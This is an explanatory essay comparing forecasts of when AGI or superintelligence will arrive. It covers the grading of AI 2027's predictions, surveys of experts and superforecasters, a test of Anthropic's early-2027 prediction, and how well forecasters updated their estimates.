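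Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many forecasters, is another common source of 2028 dates. AI Forecast Ledger tracks one of these forecasts, for "weakly general AI". To qualify, a single system must pass a version of the Turing test, do well on a reading test and on the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam, and learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. That is a much lower standard than most definitions of AGI set, let alone definitions of superintelligence.

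### Why some people expect it later

Until this autumn, Patel was a prominent advocate of longer timelines. In a June post for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), he argued that models couldn't learn on the job as people do, and that this would limit their usefulness. He expected a broken early version of such learning to appear before a full solution and give some warning, because labs have reasons to release innovations quickly.

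As late as early 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects it by 2030, mainly because AI has improved so fast at work that a computer can check, and because of what that implies for AI research. METR's assessment of Anthropic also influenced him. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) repeats his old objection that models are less productive at work because they lack the ability to learn, and rejects the idea that GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar jobs. But he now thinks AI could take over AI research anyway, and that the automated researchers could then give models that ability.

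*Frozen skills aren't general intelligence* starts from the same weakness but reaches the opposite conclusion, putting the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well below 1 in 1,000. On this view, general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly, so a huge collection of skills that a model learned slowly doesn't qualify, and bigger models won't help. The essay also argues that accounts of a short path to AGI contradict themselves or rely on steps that are impossible given what we know about AI.

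The 1 in 1,000 estimate is far too low, although the point about learning is a good one and nobody has shown that a lab is about to solve the problem. The estimate gives almost no chance of a new learning method in seven years, during which labs will spend trillions of dollars and AI will do a growing share of the research. To justify it, forecasters would have to be wrong no more than once in every thousand such claims, and AI forecasters have made large mistakes in the past two years.

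Williams (2026), who calls for responsible scepticism, offers a more moderate view. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* separates three claims: that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon after it arrives. Each claim combines a direction with a speed, and a reader can accept the direction without the speed. This seems a sensible way to disagree with Kokotajlo without denying that AI is speeding up research.

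Surveys of AI researchers, who aren't necessarily experts at forecasting, have tended to produce much later dates. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The corresponding date for every occupation, rather than every task, was 2116. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year difference suggests that many respondents hadn't thought deeply about the question.

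### How *AI 2027* has fared

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, checked its numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They calculated how fast each measure progressed relative to the scenario, so one that took twelve months to reach a level the scenario reached in six had a pace of 50%. In February they put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised this to about 75% after a preliminary look at newer data. They judged most of the non-numerical predictions, such as unreliable personal assistants in mid-2025, to be on pace.

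| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading lab's yearly revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading lab's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Help that AI gives to AI research, late 2025 | Growing | About the level the authors had assumed for the start of the scenario |
| Size of the largest training run | Growing | Probably no run much larger than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 |

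The 65% figure depends on some debatable choices. When Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over individual predictions instead of categories, the mean pace was 75% and the median 84%, though they considered this a worse indicator. Progress in coding time horizons was 1.04 times as fast as in a central trajectory from their 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the curve they originally published, which contained an error.

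The grade can be converted into a date for superintelligence. The scenario reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, 33 months after publication. If real progress stays at p times the scenario's pace, superintelligence would arrive 33 / p months after publication.

| Pace | Months from April 2025 | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33 | End of 2027 |
| 75% | 44 | Around the end of 2028 |
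| 65% | 51 | Mid-2029 |

Revising the pace from 65% to 75% therefore moves the date from 2029 to almost exactly the 2028 date. However, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in training compute and staff to slow, so they moved their own estimate at the 65% pace from mid-2029 to mid-2030. A similar adjustment would push the 75% date into 2029.

The calculation also assumes that the second half of the scenario is right, in which automated research produces a superintelligence within a year. Accurate predictions about revenue and coding scores in 2025 are weak evidence about whether that would happen. One of the measures most relevant to that question, how much AI helps with AI research, has swung widely. It was behind the scenario in February, but in November, after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project put it five months ahead.

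### Who underestimated AI, and by how much

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than almost anyone else, and it has been more accurate than most other forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts, and his own, with about 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

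| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most people: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most people: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
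| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

(The three-hour time horizon is hard to square with the 70 minutes that Huxiu gave for GPT-6 at the same success rate. The two figures probably come from different tests.)

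The largest error, in the last row, comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their median forecast was wrong by about 28 years. Todd did little better, giving it a 7% chance by December 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and finding something new. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

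Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. He didn't know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue, so he often chose a number halfway between the old and new trends. He also misread the early part of benchmark curves. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, and the same growth would take a score of 10% to 20%, not 12%. A score of 2% that doubles every four months rises only six points in the first eight months but reaches 64% after 20 months.

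Company leaders were the main exception, and Todd found them only slightly too optimistic. What they predicted would happen in six months typically took six to eighteen. If we multiply their current forecasts by the same factor of one to three, Altman's couple of years from February 2026 becomes early 2028 to early 2032, and Amodei's year or two becomes mid-2027 to mid-2032. Both ranges include 2028, but near their early end. The rule may not hold for these forecasts, because Todd derived it from near-term forecasts of much smaller steps than superintelligence.

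Not everyone was too slow. Epoch AI compared the results for 2025 with a survey of people who follow AI closely.

| Benchmark, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 81% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right about mathematics, too low on computer use and hacking, and too high on software engineering. Forecasters also correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by now. Todd had written that most of the economy would continue much as normal for a while.

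### Testing Anthropic's prediction

Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 will be the first of the leaders' big forecasts to come due. Greenblatt set out how to check it in autumn 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. The company had written to the US government that it expected such systems to "emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and he inferred from its descriptions that they would be able to do three things:

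1. Automate AI research and development fully or almost fully, with progress at least as fast as people could manage.
2. Do almost all the research work that people can do remotely at a given company, in most scientific fields.
3. Do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though perhaps not all at once, for lack of chips.

He considers the prediction false if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. He put the chance of it coming true at about 6%, though he thought powerful AI was more likely than not to arrive within ten years.

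To make the forecast testable before July 2027, Greenblatt also worked out what should happen along the way. He compressed the *AI 2027* timeline to 60% of its length, so that powerful AI would finish training in March 2027.

| Date | What should have happened | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Engineers work almost 3 times as fast, and AI usually completes two-week tasks | Kwa estimated a labour uplift of about 2.5 at Anthropic, and staff reported about 5 |
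| September 2026 | Engineers work 5 times as fast, and AI usually completes tasks that take many months | Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 far from able to substitute for its engineers |
| December 2026 | AI can do almost all research engineering | No lab has announced this |
| February 2027 | AI can do almost all AI research | Not yet due |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI exists | Not yet due |

Anthropic was close to this timeline on speed in June and may have been ahead of it by October, when staff reported an uplift of 12, but it is well behind on independence. OpenAI's agents usually needed a person's help to complete tasks lasting four to eight hours, and such a system can't reliably complete a project lasting months. The prediction will therefore probably fail unless the remaining gaps close within a few months.

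Greenblatt's expectations were too cautious in at least one respect. He extrapolated a trend that had AI reaching a three-hour time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026, but according to Todd, it got there in April. Greenblatt also expected engineers at the leading companies to be about twice as fast by early 2027, and Kwa's estimate suggests Anthropic passed that level in the spring.

Anthropic may deserve less blame for a missed forecast than it seems. Greenblatt wasn't sure whether the company meant a probability above 50% or one closer to 25%, and even well-calibrated 50% forecasts are wrong half the time. Amodei's earlier forecast that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025 was also too early, but by mid-2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code.

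Greenblatt notes that public evidence could take longer to settle the question if labs don't release their most powerful models quickly. Anthropic's employees should be able to tell whether AI has taken over their research, but outsiders might have to wait.

### What a record on benchmarks can tell us

Someone who forecast FrontierMath results correctly deserves more trust on the next mathematics test, and probably on when AI will automate most coding, which can also be checked. Their record is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because an AI could score highly on every existing test without being superintelligent.

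Suppose a forecaster thinks superintelligence is ten years away. They expect AI to need four years to master everything that a computer can check, and then six more to learn management, diplomacy and other work that has no clear score. If progress on benchmarks turns out to be twice as fast as they expected, the first period shrinks to two years, but the total is still

2 + 6 = 8 years.

The forecaster was wrong by a factor of two about benchmarks but should move the date by only a fifth. Kokotajlo would object that AI researchers could shorten the second period too, and he may be right. We can't determine which of them is right from the benchmark scores, because they measure only the first period.

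Open Philanthropy found a similar result in an older check of Metaculus forecasts. Forecasters in a tournament with cash prizes underestimated progress on benchmarks, but other measures of AI progress didn't show the same pattern. Forecasters can underestimate benchmark gains while overestimating other kinds of progress.

People also tend to be too sure of their forecasts. Carlini (2025) asked readers for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the right answer to questions about AI in 2027. On one question, about programming contests, so many ranges didn't overlap that at most half of the respondents could be right, whatever the answer. The same overconfidence appeared on every question. This is a reason to distrust both very high and very low probabilities of superintelligence in 2028.

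Past failed predictions are limited evidence about when AGI will arrive. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that within 20 years machines would do any work a man could do. In the same year, I. J. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 1970, Marvin Minsky predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. These were leading experts, so their mistakes are a good reason not to trust a date just because an expert gave it. But any forecast whose date passes before AGI arrives is a failure, so the list would look much the same one year before AGI as fifty years before. The archive also collects only failures, so it can't show how often forecasters expected slower progress than actually occurred.

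### Whether the changes of mind look like learning

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracked forecasters who had published at least two dates for roughly the same milestone, when AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Between 2023 and early 2025, most moved their dates earlier. During 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei, Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community all moved theirs later, and only Todd moved his earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier.

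The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported in January 2026 that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast, just before he began to move it earlier again.

Forecasters had good reason to revise their forecasts as new evidence came in. The evidence in 2025 was fairly disappointing, with slow progress on SWE-bench Verified and little sign that AI was speeding up research. Early 2026 brought Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and faster growth in time horizons.

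But a good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next change. Suppose someone gives superintelligence by 2028 a 30% chance, and thinks that next month they will be equally likely to say 30% or 50%. They should already be saying

0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 50% = 40%.

The FutureSearch article admits to roughly this problem, since its author felt they knew which way their forecast would move next. When forecasters keep moving in the same direction, they have probably been reacting too little each time. In April, August and November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, which fits this pattern. So does Mowshowitz's complaint that much of the November change should have come months sooner.

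Reversals are a sign of the opposite mistake. There is a simple way to check for them, because a well-calibrated forecaster's probability p should move only as much as it reduces their uncertainty. On average,

sum of squared changes in p = fall in p × (1 − p).

Suppose a forecaster goes from 50% to 30% in 2025, then to 60% and 70% in 2026. The squared changes add up to 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.14. Uncertainty has fallen by only 0.04, from 0.25 to 0.21, so the forecaster has moved 3.5 times as much as we would expect. One person might do this by bad luck. When a whole group does it, bad luck is still possible because they all read the same news, but they also likely gave too much weight to the most recent events.

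Tadepalli thinks the November changes went too far. He calls them "suspiciously asymmetric" and mentions people who wrote that METR's results had made them feel physically ill. METR had measured only Anthropic, and Google DeepMind had reported no significant acceleration a month earlier. Anyone who chose an earlier date because of Anthropic's results should also have moved it back a little because of DeepMind's.

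Both criticisms can be right because they apply to different people. Someone who moved their forecast for superintelligence from the 2040s to the 2030s in November was probably catching up with evidence they had ignored. But a person who already expected it around 2029 and now treats 2027 as the default has probably given one redacted report too much weight.
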